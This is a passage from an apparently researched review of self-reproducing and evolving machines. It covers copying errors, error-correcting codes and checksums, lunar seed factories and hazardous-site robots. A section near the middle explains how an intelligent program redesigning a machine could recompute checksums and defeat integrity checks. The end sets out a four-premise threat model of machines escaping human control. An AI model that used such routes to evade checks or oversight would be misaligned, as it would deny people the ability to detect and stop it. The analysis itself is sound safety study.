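|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | Slow, since useful errors are rare | None, unless selection follows | Comparison with a master copy exposes them |
| Deliberate variation with selection | Many generations | Towards a higher score or more offspring | Every child differs, so people must test what each difference does |
| Redesign by an intelligent program | Possibly one revision | Towards the program's goal | Comparison exposes the change but not its purpose, and the program may replace the master copy |

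A single system could combine these routes. Eiben and colleagues note that experimenters could let robots pass on skills they learned during their lives, although biological evolution does not work that way.

### Why reproduction is not enough for evolution

A population of machines can reproduce without evolving. For it to evolve, the machines must also differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and the inherited differences must affect how many offspring a machine leaves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, use the term "units of selection" for machines that multiply and breed true but never vary. A population of these machines has no variants, so natural selection cannot change it.

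Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, uses Price's equation to put the conditions into numbers:

change in average trait = covariance of relative fitness and trait

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half the machines in a mine dig 10 tonnes of rock a day and the other half dig 12, so the average is 11. Each slow machine leaves one machine in the next generation and each fast one leaves three. The average is two, which makes relative fitness 0.5 for the slow machines and 1.5 for the fast ones. The covariance is the average of fitness times digging rate, minus the product of the two averages:

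(0.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 12) ÷ 2 − 1 × 11 = 0.5

The average therefore rises by half a tonne, to 11.5 tonnes. If every machine dug exactly 11 tonnes, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay the same, however fast the population grew. The covariance would also be zero if fast and slow machines left equal numbers of offspring. If the fast machines were fast only because they worked on softer ground, their offspring would not inherit the advantage, so the equation would need a correction.

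Variation, heredity and selection achieve little if they operate only briefly. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, argues that they are sufficient for limited evolution but not for open-ended evolution. Yudkowsky adds that complex new features require accurate inheritance and frequent replacement of the population over many generations. By his calculation, a mutation that gives its bearers 3 per cent more offspring takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000, if it spreads at all.

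A growing population of large machines would run out of material long before that, because 10-tonne machines that tripled in number every generation would outweigh the Moon after 40 generations. It takes 13 generations to reach 1.6 million machines, and in that time a line that grew 3 per cent faster than the rest would increase its share of the population by less than half. Once growth stopped, evolution could continue only as new machines replaced worn-out ones.

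However, even a simple change can be dangerous. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined machines that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation, without a long period of refinement, could remove that circuit from one machine's offspring, which would then go on multiplying while all the others stopped.

### Self-copying programs that barely evolved

In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze tested whether programs that can copy themselves can also evolve. They used Avida, a simulated world in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. Each program is a string of letters, and each letter stands for one of 26 possible instructions. To reproduce, a program must reserve some memory, copy itself there and split off the copy. Programs that copy themselves faster tend to leave more offspring.

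Most Avida experiments start with a human-written program. This team instead generated 3 billion random strings, a billion each of 8, 15 and 30 letters, and ran them to find out which could reproduce. They counted a program only if its offspring could reproduce too, which ruled out many that split once but had offspring that could not. The search found 170 self-copiers, of which six had 8 letters, 58 had 15 and 106 had 30.

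Each self-copier then founded ten separate populations of 3,600 programs, which evolved for 1,000 generations with random mutations. Most more than doubled their fitness, but about 3 per cent did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these "evolutionarily sterile". The label overstates the result, because a program that fails to double its fitness may still have some beneficial mutations.

A second experiment rewarded the 15-letter programs for performing logical operations as well as for copying quickly. After 10,000 generations, each of the 58 programs had gained a new ability in at least one of its ten runs. In this simulated world, programs that could copy themselves usually, but not always, evolved substantially. An engineer who wants a self-reproducing machine that cannot evolve would probably have to design it that way.

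### How often a copy contains an error

The first step in preventing evolution is to copy the description accurately. Ellery and Eiben give a formula from biology for copying fidelity, F, the share of copies that contain no errors:

F = e<sup>−RL</sup>

R is the error rate per symbol, and L is the number of symbols in the description. Their product, RL, is the average number of errors per copy.

Suppose a machine's description is a billion bits long. At one error per billion bits, RL is 1 and F is e<sup>−1</sup>, so about 37 per cent of copies are exact, though some contain several errors. The table compares this with a higher and a lower error rate. The last column gives the number of new errors made while a population grows to 1.6 million machines.

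| Error rate per bit | Average errors per copy | Exact copies | New errors in 1.6 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> | 1,000 | Practically none | 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 | 37% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 1.6 |

Ellery and Eiben describe the highest of these rates as typical of spacecraft communications and the middle one as routinely achievable in space. They want the lowest for self-reproducing machines.

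Errors also accumulate, because each machine passes on the errors it inherited. If the population triples for 13 generations at one error per billion bits, and the errors do not affect reproduction, only about 1,300 of the 1.6 million machines would still have the original description. At the lowest rate, the one or two errors would probably occur late, since the last generation makes two-thirds of all the copies. But if one occurred in the first copy, a third of the final population would inherit it.

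Longer descriptions need more accurate copying. Making 1.6 million copies of the 300-gigabit description in NASA's 1980 plan for a lunar factory would introduce about 480 errors in total, even at one error per 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

### How codes correct errors

An error-correcting code stores extra bits so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to write every bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If one of the three flips and the machine reads 101, it takes a majority vote and restores the 1. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two of the three bits flip. If each bit flips independently with a small probability p, the probability of a wrong answer is about 3p<sup>2</sup>.

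With one raw error per million bits, voting reduces the rate to about three in a trillion. Making 1.6 million copies of a billion-bit description would then leave about 4,800 errors instead of 1.6 billion, but voting requires three times as much memory. Other codes need less. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any single error among the seven.

Ellery and Eiben propose nesting codes, or protecting a message with one code and then protecting the result with another. Applying the simple voting code twice takes nine bits of memory for each original bit and lowers the error rate to about 3 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. The chance of even one error in the 1.6 million copies would then be less than one in 20 million.

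Those figures depend on errors being independent, but real faults often come in bursts that damage neighbouring bits. A burst could corrupt all three copies of a bit if they were stored side by side. Spacecraft therefore combine two codes, one of which, Reed-Solomon, is good at repairing bursts. The standard combination that Ellery and Eiben cite needs about 2.3 times the original memory.

For their lunar machine, they suggest keeping perhaps five copies of the description as well as several layers of codes. In magnetic-core memory at its late-1960s density, five copies of the NASA factory's description would fill 1.5 million cubic metres, even without the codes.

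Ellery and Eiben accept that these measures may slow evolution rather than prevent it. The equipment that corrects errors can fail, and a line of machines without it would produce variants faster. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which natural selection favours cells that have lost their DNA-repair mechanisms.

### Machines that any mutation would break

As a further defence, Freitas and Merkle recommend making sure that mutants cannot reproduce. Mutations may still occur, but they are not inherited, so the population cannot evolve. Freitas and Merkle were concerned with microscopic manufacturing robots, but the same reasoning applies to machines of any size.

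One way to detect errors in a machine's description is to use a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description. Before building a copy, the machine recalculates the number and compares it with the expected value. If they differ, the machine stops construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Yudkowsky's essay describes a similar proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble all of them.

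Another method is to make the design brittle, so that small changes ruin it. Freitas and Merkle prefer a blueprint, which lists the parts and where they go, to a recipe, which lists the steps for building them. Changing an early step in a recipe can transform the whole machine, while changing a late one may only adjust a detail, so mutations can produce both large and small changes. Von Neumann favoured a recipe because he wanted to explain how machines could become more complex. The mother robot's genotypes were also recipes, which suited an experiment in evolution but would be a poor choice for a machine that must stay the same.

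How a design was found also matters. In a comment that Freitas and Merkle quote, Yudkowsky argues that evolved designs tolerate mutation well because they arose through a long series of small changes that worked, while designs that an engineer reasoned out are more likely to contain precise patterns that break easily. The Avida results give this some support. The hand-written program gained new abilities in only one of its ten runs, the worst record of any program in that experiment. But this was only one program, and it did evolve.

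Testing whether every mutation is fatal would be impractical. A billion-bit description has a billion possible single-bit changes and about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible pairs of changes. A checksum avoids this problem because it rejects altered descriptions regardless of what the changes would do.

Rejecting mutants also makes the machines less productive. At one error per billion bits, a checksum would reject 63 per cent of the copies. If the machines did not replace the rejected copies, the population after 13 generations would be about 1,300 instead of 1.6 million. Designers would therefore want to correct errors first and use the checksum to catch the few that remained.

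### Traits that pass outside the instructions

Codes and checksums protect the description, but a machine may inherit a fault from the equipment that built it. Freitas and Merkle quote an example from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, in which a badly made robot arm builds more arms with the same defect. The description does not change, so a checksum would not detect the defect. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA.

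Yudkowsky doubts that these faults could drive much evolution, because most would have little effect on reproduction. His example is a defect that shortens a 1,000-second copying time by a hundred-thousandth of a second. This is a good argument against the gradual evolution of complex features, but it does not rule out an inherited fault that disables a safety device.

Such faults may be more likely to wear a population out than to improve it. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers self-reproducing spacecraft that spread from star to star. If imprecise machines build even less precise ones, quality could decline until reproduction stops, although not a single bit of the instructions has changed. He illustrates this with a simple model:

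S = q<sup>n</sup> and T = k ÷ (S − 0.1)

Kowald assumes that each generation of machines keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's function, and that machines can no longer reproduce once they have only 10 per cent of the original function. Making a copy takes about 500 years at the start, and reproduction becomes impossible after 45 generations.

A population that needed only 13 generations would not reach that point, but its last machines would work about half as well as the first one and take roughly twice as long to copy themselves. The 5 per cent loss is only an illustration, since nobody has built a machine on which to measure it. The model also leaves out selection, which would favour the better-made machines.

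Kowald acknowledges that sufficiently precise manufacturing would prevent the collapse. Living cells are precise enough to avoid it, even though their ribosomes also make the proteins for new ribosomes. More precision and more inspections would make a machine larger and slower to reproduce, so he expects designers to accept less of both if they need only a limited number of generations.

### When the change is deliberate

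If an intelligent program rewrites a machine's description and calculates new check bits and a new checksum, every later copy can pass every test. The error-correcting codes would then protect the new design from mutation as well as they protected the old one.

*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* makes a broader version of this argument. A fixed reference copy is enough to repair a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, but if a system is supposed to learn, the copy cannot show which changes are mistakes. The essay relies on reasoning, not experiments, and defines a fully autonomous AI as one that continually learns. Its argument has little force against a machine like Ellery's, in which fixed circuits would control behaviour. It applies much more directly to a self-reproducing factory where an agent like the one in JARVIS is in charge of design.

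People could still find every difference by comparing the new description with an independent copy of the old one, but judging whether the new machine was safe would be harder. A written explanation from the program might help. Reviewers would also need physical tests, because robots can pass in simulation and fail on the real course, as RoboBuilder's did.

Ellery and Eiben briefly consider letting machines learn and evolve while people steer the direction of change, for example through the score used to select parents. They doubt this would give people full control, and they argue that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

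## Uses in space and in hazardous places on Earth

The main practical reason to want machines that design, build or copy other machines is to get work done in places where people cannot yet live. The argument for using them in space has three premises:

1. A site on the Moon or Mars must be ready before people arrive to live there.
2. Signal delay and unknown ground limit both remote control and designs that engineers fix in advance.
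3. Launching a seed factory, a small set of machines that grows into a large industry from local materials, costs less than launching everything the factory would make.

Missions that need a finished site have a reason to send robots that can build. Communication delays and unknown ground are reasons to let robots act, and perhaps redesign themselves, without waiting for instructions from Earth. The only reason to let them build copies of themselves is the cost of launching.

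### A site that is ready before people arrive

Settlers on another world need somewhere safe to go on the day they land. Turyshev (2026) argues in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* that power, life support, communications, radiation protection and emergency reserves must all be working before the first crew leaves Earth.

On Mars, keeping the dose from cosmic rays within the limit that Turyshev chose takes about 63,000 tonnes of soil for each hectare of living space. Landing that mass from Earth would take 630 deliveries of 100 tonnes each, so the soil has to come from Mars. If robots do not pile it up beforehand, the crew must do so while exposed to the radiation.

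The premise is sound for long stays but not for short visits. The Apollo astronauts landed on unprepared ground. NASA plans to land crews on the Moon in 2028, four years before its 2032 target for a permanent presence, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026). Robots can also get a site ready early without manufacturing anything there, by unpacking and connecting a base sent entirely from Earth.

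### Remote control across a delay

A person steering a distant robot sees the result of a command only after a signal has travelled there and back. Turyshev's rule of thumb is that any back-and-forth movement the operator is trying to correct should last at least eight times as long as this delay.

| Place | Signal delay, there and back | Quickest movement an operator could correct |
|---|---|---|
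| Moon | 2.56 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest (55 million km) | 6 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest (400 million km) | 44 minutes | 6 hours |

Controlling robots on the Moon remotely is slow but practical. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, suggest that operators handle a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings while the real robot imitates their movements a moment later. They think this would work even for screwing parts together by hand. Operators on the ground already use a robot called Dextre to replace 100-kilogram batteries on the outside of the International Space Station.

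The number of operators is another limit. Turyshev calculates that 100 robots that each need half an hour of help a day would take up 50 hours of operators' time daily. If each needed only five minutes, the total would be about eight hours. More autonomy would therefore save labour on the Moon, and fast work on Mars requires it. A robot there must limit the force it applies, avoid collisions and withdraw when something goes wrong, all by itself, while people on Earth choose its goals.

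A robot can do all of that without designing other robots. Signal delay is also a weak reason for dropping human review of new designs. Eiben estimated that one evolved robot takes 12 hours to manufacture. Sending its design from Mars to Earth and receiving approval would add at most 44 minutes, plus the reviewer's time. The longest interruption would come roughly every two years, when the Sun blocks radio contact with Mars for about two weeks.

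### Unknown ground

In a 2021 article in The Conversation, Emma Hart, a computer scientist on the ARE project, argued for robots that evolve on site. As in Eiben's rainforest example, engineers cannot know in advance what kind of body will suit an unexplored planet. Biological evolution has solved problems of this kind millions of times. Hart concluded that robots sent ahead of people should evolve too, which would require them to manufacture, assemble and test their successors without human oversight. Like Eiben, she would combine simulated and physical evolution. Robots that performed badly would be recycled into new ones.

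The case for machines that design and build other machines is strongest for places that nobody can survey first and that are too far away for a second delivery. Hart's example is a planet around another star. For the Moon and Mars, engineers can send a scout, study what it finds and design the next machine to suit. Fixed designs may also cope with new ground better than Hart assumes. NASA JPL's *NASA Awards Moon Base Transportation, Technology, Science Projects* announces a lunar rover called PROMISE, which engineers will build from spare parts and test models of two Mars rovers. NASA has checked that the hardware can withstand conditions near the Moon's south pole.

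Exploring with a rover is easier than digging or paving for years, so construction machines could still run into unexpected ground conditions. But evolving machines on site would also be difficult. The ARE fabricator could not make its own motors, sensors or computers, and useful new bodies were rare even in a laboratory.

### The 1980 lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group met at the University of Santa Clara in California to design a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published the group's report, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe how the factory would start from a 100-tonne seed:

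1. A spacecraft maps the landing area in detail and the seed lands near the middle.
2. Robots put up temporary solar panels and a network of radio beacons, which the machines use to find their positions.
3. Mining robots level the ground, and five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a platform of basalt slabs. Paving takes a year.
4. Robots set up equipment on the platform for refining soil, making parts and assembling machines, under a canopy of solar cells.
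5. The finished factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year. It can use them to grow, to build a copy elsewhere or to make other products.

The factory had to prepare its own site before it could copy itself. The group chose the mass and the one-year copying time as trial values to show that the idea was plausible. Freitas and Zachary call the estimates for individual components crude.

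Their calculation of closure is more informative. For each chemical element, they worked out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

The factory needs R = O / (I × E) kilograms of soil to supply an element for each kilogram of machinery, where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the refinery recovers. If an element makes up 5 per cent of the machinery and 0.5 per cent of the soil, and the refinery recovers 93 per cent of it, R is about 11 kilograms. The element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory needs, because the same soil can supply all the others.

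A design that used only 18 elements needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, while one with the same mixture of 84 elements as US industry needed 2,984 kilograms. Both could get more than 90 per cent of their material from 14 kilograms of soil or less per kilogram of machinery, so nearly all the extra digging was for the last few per cent. Freitas and Zachary therefore thought it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent of the material from Earth. The calculation covers only raw materials, and a factory with the right elements might still be unable to make a computer chip.

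They also estimated that output could reach a million tonnes a year within ten years, assuming that every machine helps to build the next copy with no loss of efficiency. Their simpler rule, in which each factory builds its own copy and the number doubles every year, gives about 51,000 tonnes.

Later factories did not have to be exact copies. The group expected people to improve or enlarge them "by remote design and control". People would choose the changes, and the machines would pass them on to the factories they built.

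### Starting with a factory that cannot copy itself

In a 2013 journal paper, Metzger and colleagues aimed to launch much less. Their first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, small chemical plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It can make only a cruder second generation, not copies of itself, because the only metals available are poor alloys. The second-generation machines have to be about 2.5 times as heavy to be strong enough.

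Each generation of machines is more advanced than the last. The process has been compared to repeating industrial history from the 1700s onwards, with the advantage that engineers on Earth already know how everything works. Earth supplies the electronics at first. The third generation gets 90 per cent of its electronics from the Moon, the fourth 95, the fifth 99 and the sixth all of them. If chips were never made on the Moon, the mass of chips launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry.

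In the faster version of the plan, Earth sends 41 tonnes in all, and the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slower version, Earth sends 12 tonnes, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because each generation makes something better than itself and different sites specialise in different products.

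These results depend heavily on how fast the printers work. The model assumed 0.5 kilograms an hour, when commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15. Turyshev recalculated the first set's output for a year of 8,766 hours:

output = 8 printers × printing rate × share of time with power × share of parts that pass inspection × 8,766 hours

A second-generation set would weigh about 19 tonnes. At the original rate, with power for 70 per cent of the time and no rejected parts, the printers would make 24.5 tonnes of usable parts a year and finish the set in nine or ten months. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, with power for 40 per cent of the time and one part in five rejected, they would make 2.24 tonnes a year and take more than eight years.

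To address this problem, Metzger and colleagues proposed using printers to make moulds, so that robots could cast parts much faster. They also found that making the assembly robots three times as fast reduced the mass launched from Earth to 12 tonnes, while making them a third as fast raised it to 83 tonnes. Slower growth could keep the launch mass down, but operators on Earth would have to run the machines for longer.

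### When a seed factory saves money

Turyshev's 2026 study includes a plant that makes useful products from local material but does not copy itself. The plant weighs 100 tonnes and needs 5 tonnes of spare parts a year. A tenth of the material in its products still comes from Earth, and so does the power equipment. If the plant makes Q tonnes a year, the total mass launched over ten years is:

- with the plant: 150 + 1.34Q tonnes
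- without the plant: 10Q tonnes

The two are equal when Q is about 17, so a base that needs less than 17 tonnes a year should order its goods from Earth. At 100 tonnes a year, the plant reduces the total from 1,000 tonnes to 284, or to 419 if it takes three years to reach full output. If local products have to be twice as heavy as imported ones to do the same job, the break-even point rises to 41 tonnes a year.

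| Study | Mass from Earth | Growth | Closure by mass | Imported parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study | 100 tonnes, plus parts for each copy | One year to set up, then 100 tonnes of machinery a year | About 90–95% if it imports the difficult parts | Electronics, ball bearings, precision instruments |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12–41 tonnes in all | Six generations in about 20 years | Rises to 100% | Robots and electronics at first, finally none |
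| Turyshev | 123 tonnes at first, 284–419 tonnes over ten years | None; makes up to 100 tonnes of products a year | 90% of the material in its products | Ingredients, spare parts and power equipment |

The money saved on launches has to cover the cost of developing the plant. Metzger and colleagues assume that putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit costs $10,000, and that each kilogram landed on the Moon requires four in orbit. At the resulting $40,000 per kilogram landed, the 716 tonnes that Turyshev's plant saves would be worth about $29 billion. If reaching orbit cost $2,000 a kilogram, which is within the range SpaceX predicted in 2012, the saving would be under $6 billion. Cheaper launches therefore reduce the need for a seed factory, although they also make it cheaper to send. Both estimates leave out the cost of getting from orbit to the Moon, so they understate the saving.

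The third premise is therefore true of local production once demand is large enough, but it is much less certain for self-reproduction. A single plant can supply a base that needs 100 tonnes of goods a year. A reproducing factory makes sense if demand will keep growing far beyond what one or two plants could meet. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* argues that self-reproduction would make currently unaffordable missions on this scale feasible, such as mining asteroids or cooling the Earth from space.

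Other recent proposals also stop short of self-reproduction. Space Settlement Progress' *An architecture for in situ production of bioplastics* describes Mars Seed, about 20 tonnes of equipment that robots would assemble to make plastic for habitats. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* instead proposes complete closure, but its plan needs material from asteroids as well as the Moon.

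### Site preparation, task by task

Digging is harder in low gravity. A machine on the Moon weighs a sixth of what it does on Earth, so it may slide backwards when its bucket pushes into the soil. Engineers have tried rotating drums with small scoops, arranged in pairs that turn in opposite directions so that the forces largely cancel. Turyshev reports that a 67-kilogram NASA prototype used about 0.76 watt-hours of energy for each kilogram of soil it delivered. In a separate test on Earth, a machine with such drums collected soil at 778 kilograms an hour in short runs. The estimated rate fell to 172 kilograms an hour when it included a ten-metre journey to unload.

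At that rate, 42 machines working half the time would need two years to cover a hectare of Martian living space with 63,000 tonnes of soil. Even if each machine weighed a tonne, the fleet would weigh less than a thousandth as much as the soil, so it could come from Earth and would not need to reproduce. But the machines would have to dig through abrasive dust for years, and neither test lasted long enough to show that they could.

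Mining robots can also level the ground with a different attachment, such as the grading blade in the 1980 plan. According to Turyshev, the easiest products to make locally are graded roads, trenches, banks of soil and loose radiation shielding, because they only have to hold their shape and carry a load. The robots would need to survey the ground as they worked, because a slightly wrong slope can make a tall structure lean.

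Compaction presses loose soil together so it does not sink under a load. Low gravity is again a problem, because a one-tonne roller pushes down with about 1,600 newtons on the Moon, compared with 9,800 on Earth. Robots could fill a hollow roller with soil, shake the ground or go over it more often. They would also have to test how firm the soil is, especially under foundations.

Landing pads have to withstand rocket exhaust, which can blast loose soil at nearby equipment. Because the first lander will arrive before any pad exists, Turyshev proposes setting aside an initial landing area well away from the later base. For permanent pads, robots could melt soil into a solid surface. In a test on Earth, researchers used a laser to melt imitation lunar soil into interlocking slabs about 25 centimetres across. Ten small samples had an average compressive strength of 94 megapascals, stronger than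 most concrete, but their strength varied widely (the standard deviation was 56 megapascals). The test did not establish whether the slabs would survive sudden heating.

Melting also takes a lot of energy. A pad of 1,000 square metres, 5 centimetres thick, contains 140 tonnes of material. Turyshev calculates that melting it would require 176 megawatt-hours if 30 per cent of the energy reached the soil. A 100-kilowatt supply, available half the time, would take about 147 days to provide that much energy. Most stretches of road don't need to be melted, although busy ones may need a hard surface to keep down dust.

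The simplest way to make a shelter is to land a sealed module and cover it with soil. The soil needs no strength of its own, but the structure underneath must support it. The soil shield on Mars would press down with about 23 kilopascals, or 2.3 tonnes of force per square metre. Robots could also make ceramic blocks for unpressurised garages and storerooms. Building an airtight home locally is much harder because its walls must withstand internal air pressure without cracking or leaking.

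NASA has also tested automated assembly in a laboratory on Earth. In its ARMADAS project, three robots built a structure about a metre across from identical blocks, working for about 100 hours over several weeks. The robots were given finished parts and a plan, so the experiment is good evidence for automated assembly but not for automated manufacture or design. Larger structures would also need careful inspection. Turyshev calculates that if each of 4,000 joints has one chance in 10,000 of a hidden serious defect, the chance that no joint has such a defect is only 67 per cent.

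### Lunar plans in late 2026

NASA is preparing a base near the Moon's south pole. bb.lv's *Через шесть лет на Луне может появиться первый обитаемый комплекс* (2026) describes three phases: robotic missions with standardised equipment, then infrastructure that people can use for limited periods, then a permanent base. NASA has dropped its plan for a space station in lunar orbit to concentrate on the surface.

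The first element of NASA's Moon base should launch in December 2026, with robotic missions almost every month from early 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA targets December launch for first Moon Base element*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, gave the December date in a speech. The timetable depends on several commercial landers being ready in turn. One early mission will carry cameras to study how a lander's thrusters disturb the soil, which should help engineers design landing pads.

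Two companies are building rovers that operators will control remotely until astronauts drive them. Origo's *Rejtélyes küldetésre indulnak a NASA holdjárói* (2026) reports that the rovers should arrive on the Moon by 2028, before the crews. They may cover six kilometres a day and carry 80 kilograms of samples and equipment. NASA expects them to look for hazards, move materials and put supplies in place. The PROMISE mission should launch in late 2028, and other missions will use drones to survey the south pole, according to Fakti.bg's *NASA announces projects for a future lunar base*.

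In November 2026, NASA chose eight companies to compete for cargo deliveries worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It also wants a nuclear reactor for the base to be ready for launch by 2030. NASA intends to have equipment in place before people arrive, but it is relying on machines that people have designed and built on Earth. The first machines will mostly survey and carry loads, and a rover that can carry 80 kilograms could not do the heavy earthmoving that a permanent base may need.

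### Which tasks need which capability

| Task | Needs automated design? | Needs self-reproduction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying the ground | No | No | Rovers designed on Earth can do it |
| Excavation, levelling and compaction | No | No | A small fleet can move far more than its own mass if it lasts |
| Landing pads and roads | No | No | The obstacles are energy and the strength of the surface |
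| Soil-covered shelters | No | No | Robots can cover modules from Earth |
| Repairs after unexpected damage | Sometimes | No | A new tool or part may help, but people on Earth may have time to design it |
| Exploring places that nobody can survey first | Possibly | No | Engineers may not know which body will work |
| Supplying a base with 100 tonnes of goods a year | No | No | One local plant can do it |
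| Building an industry of many thousands of tonnes | No | Probably | Launching all the machinery would be very expensive |
| Spreading that industry to the asteroids | Probably | Yes | Conditions vary and help from Earth is slow |

For tasks that do not require a machine to redesign itself on the Moon, engineers could still get many of the benefits of an automated search through many designs. Software might find a lighter digging drum or a better arrangement of parts, and engineers could check the result before launch.

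Machines that reproduce become more attractive as projects get larger. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* points out that an industry run by machines needs no food, air or habitable climate, so it can take a long time to build up. The paper predicts that such an industry would get its heavy materials locally from the start and import fewer complex parts over time. Site preparation would need only the earliest stage of this process.

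### Probes to other stars

The same reasoning leads to self-reproducing interstellar probes. One probe would travel to a nearby star, build copies from local material and send them on to further stars. Freitas and Zachary mention an earlier design with a seed factory weighing more than 400 tonnes.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that there are no other intelligent civilisations, because their self-replicating probes would have spread across the Galaxy by now and we would have seen them. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler had underestimated how fast such probes would multiply. They argued that the probes would already have begun to consume most of the Galaxy's matter, so no intelligent civilisation would build them, and any civilisation that found them would try to destroy them.

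Sagan and Newman's objection is a good reason not to build a probe that reproduces without limit. It is less convincing as an explanation of why we see none, because it requires every civilisation to be equally cautious and assumes that the probes never stop reproducing by themselves. Designers might limit the number of copies, or accumulated faults might stop reproduction, as in Kowald's model.

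### Nuclear sites, deep mines and the sea floor

On Earth there are no launch costs, and in most places a cable or radio link removes the signal delay. The remaining reasons to use these machines are that some places are dangerous for people and that nobody knows exactly what those places contain.

According to Hart, the first major use planned for the ARE project is cleaning up old waste in nuclear reactors. Sending people in is dangerous and expensive, and each damaged or abandoned building is different, so a system that could produce a robot for a particular room would be valuable. But the project's fabricator remained a laboratory system, and its small plastic robots were not ready to cut up or remove radioactive equipment.

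Engineers already use another method: they learn from each failed robot and design a better one. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, several robots got stuck or broke down inside the damaged buildings. Later ones went further and sent back pictures of what appeared to be melted fuel. This method has been slow, but it has used few robots, and people have known how each one worked. An evolving population of robots would need many more trials. The failed robots would be radioactive, so turning them into new ones, as Hart proposes, would contaminate the workshop, and people could not easily enter it to make repairs.

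Engineers might do better to evolve the designs in a simulation and in a clean replica of the room, inspect the best design, and then send in a single robot. Evolutionary search has worked well in this role before, and Hart gives gas nozzles and satellite antennas as examples. But the replica would have to be accurate, and engineers often lack the knowledge needed to make it so.

Deep mines have less need for machines that design other machines, because mining companies usually have maps of their tunnels and already use driverless trucks and remotely operated loaders of standard designs. If a machine proves unsuitable, workers can bring it to the surface and modify it. After a collapse or flood, however, the maps may be wrong, and a rescue team cannot wait months for a special robot. Software that could quickly design a robot to fit down a particular borehole might help, with a printer at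 the surface to make the parts and an engineer to check the result.

On the sea floor, the communication delay depends on whether the robot has a cable. Most working robots are attached to a ship by a cable that supplies power and carries signals almost instantly. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so a robot without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. From a depth of 6,000 metres, a signal takes about eight seconds to reach the surface and return, about three times as long as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. Such a robot needs a lot of autonomy, but engineers can still design its body and improve it when the ship hauls it up. Building new robots on the sea floor would be much harder, because the printers and their stock of parts would have to work under about 600 times normal air pressure.

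A lorry or ship can deliver another robot to any of the three places for far less than it would cost to develop a factory that copies itself.

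## The argument that such systems could cause a catastrophe

Robots already injure people and damage property, and people usually respond by switching off the machine and repairing it. The argument that machines could cause a catastrophe concerns those that people could not switch off in time, because there were too many of them, they had changed too much, or people had come to depend on them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows an eventual recovery, a threshold that even a serious accident at a robot factory would not reach.

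### Three risks from evolving robots

Eiben and colleagues describe one risk for each of three features of evolution: reproduction, selection and the appearance of traits that nobody selected for.

- **Multiplication** is the risk from reproduction. Robots could become so numerous that they used up the space, energy or raw materials in an area. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a plague of locusts, in which each insect is harmless but the swarm can cause a famine.
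- **Maladaptation** is the risk from selection. Robots could evolve a trait that helps with their task and harms people. They might take houses apart for the stone, cut up car tyres for the rubber or, at worst, injure people who got in the way.
- **Domination** is the risk from unselected traits. Robots that became cleverer, stronger or emotionally steadier than people could end up arranging people's lives, perhaps kindly, as a parent decides where a child may go. Nobody would be hurt, but people would lose some of their freedom to decide for themselves.

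Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots would need only the intelligence of an animal to do serious harm, since they have bodies and could work together as ants and wasps do. Many people dismiss warnings about AI because they doubt that anyone will build a machine more intelligent than a human, but this argument does not depend on such a machine. Eiben and colleagues add that a safety assessment must consider what the robots' descendants might become as well as what the present ones can do.

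They are probably right about intelligence. But a locust also finds its own food, grows its own body and produces eggs. Robots with a locust's brain but no way to make motors could not multiply into a swarm. The harder question is how the robots would get their parts.

### The argument in four premises

The worry applies to any self-reproducing or self-directing system, whether or not it evolves. In general form, the argument has four premises:

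1. The system can obtain what it needs without human suppliers.
2. It can operate outside facilities that people control.
3. Its behaviour departs from what people intended.
4. It spreads or acts faster than people can detect and stop it.

If any of the four premises is false, people can still cut off the supplies, close the building, leave the machines alone because they are doing what people wanted, or stop them in time. If all four are true, the system is out of control, but it causes a catastrophe only if it also destroys or uses up something that many people need. A runaway factory on the far side of the Moon could satisfy every premise and cost people little more than the money they invested in it.

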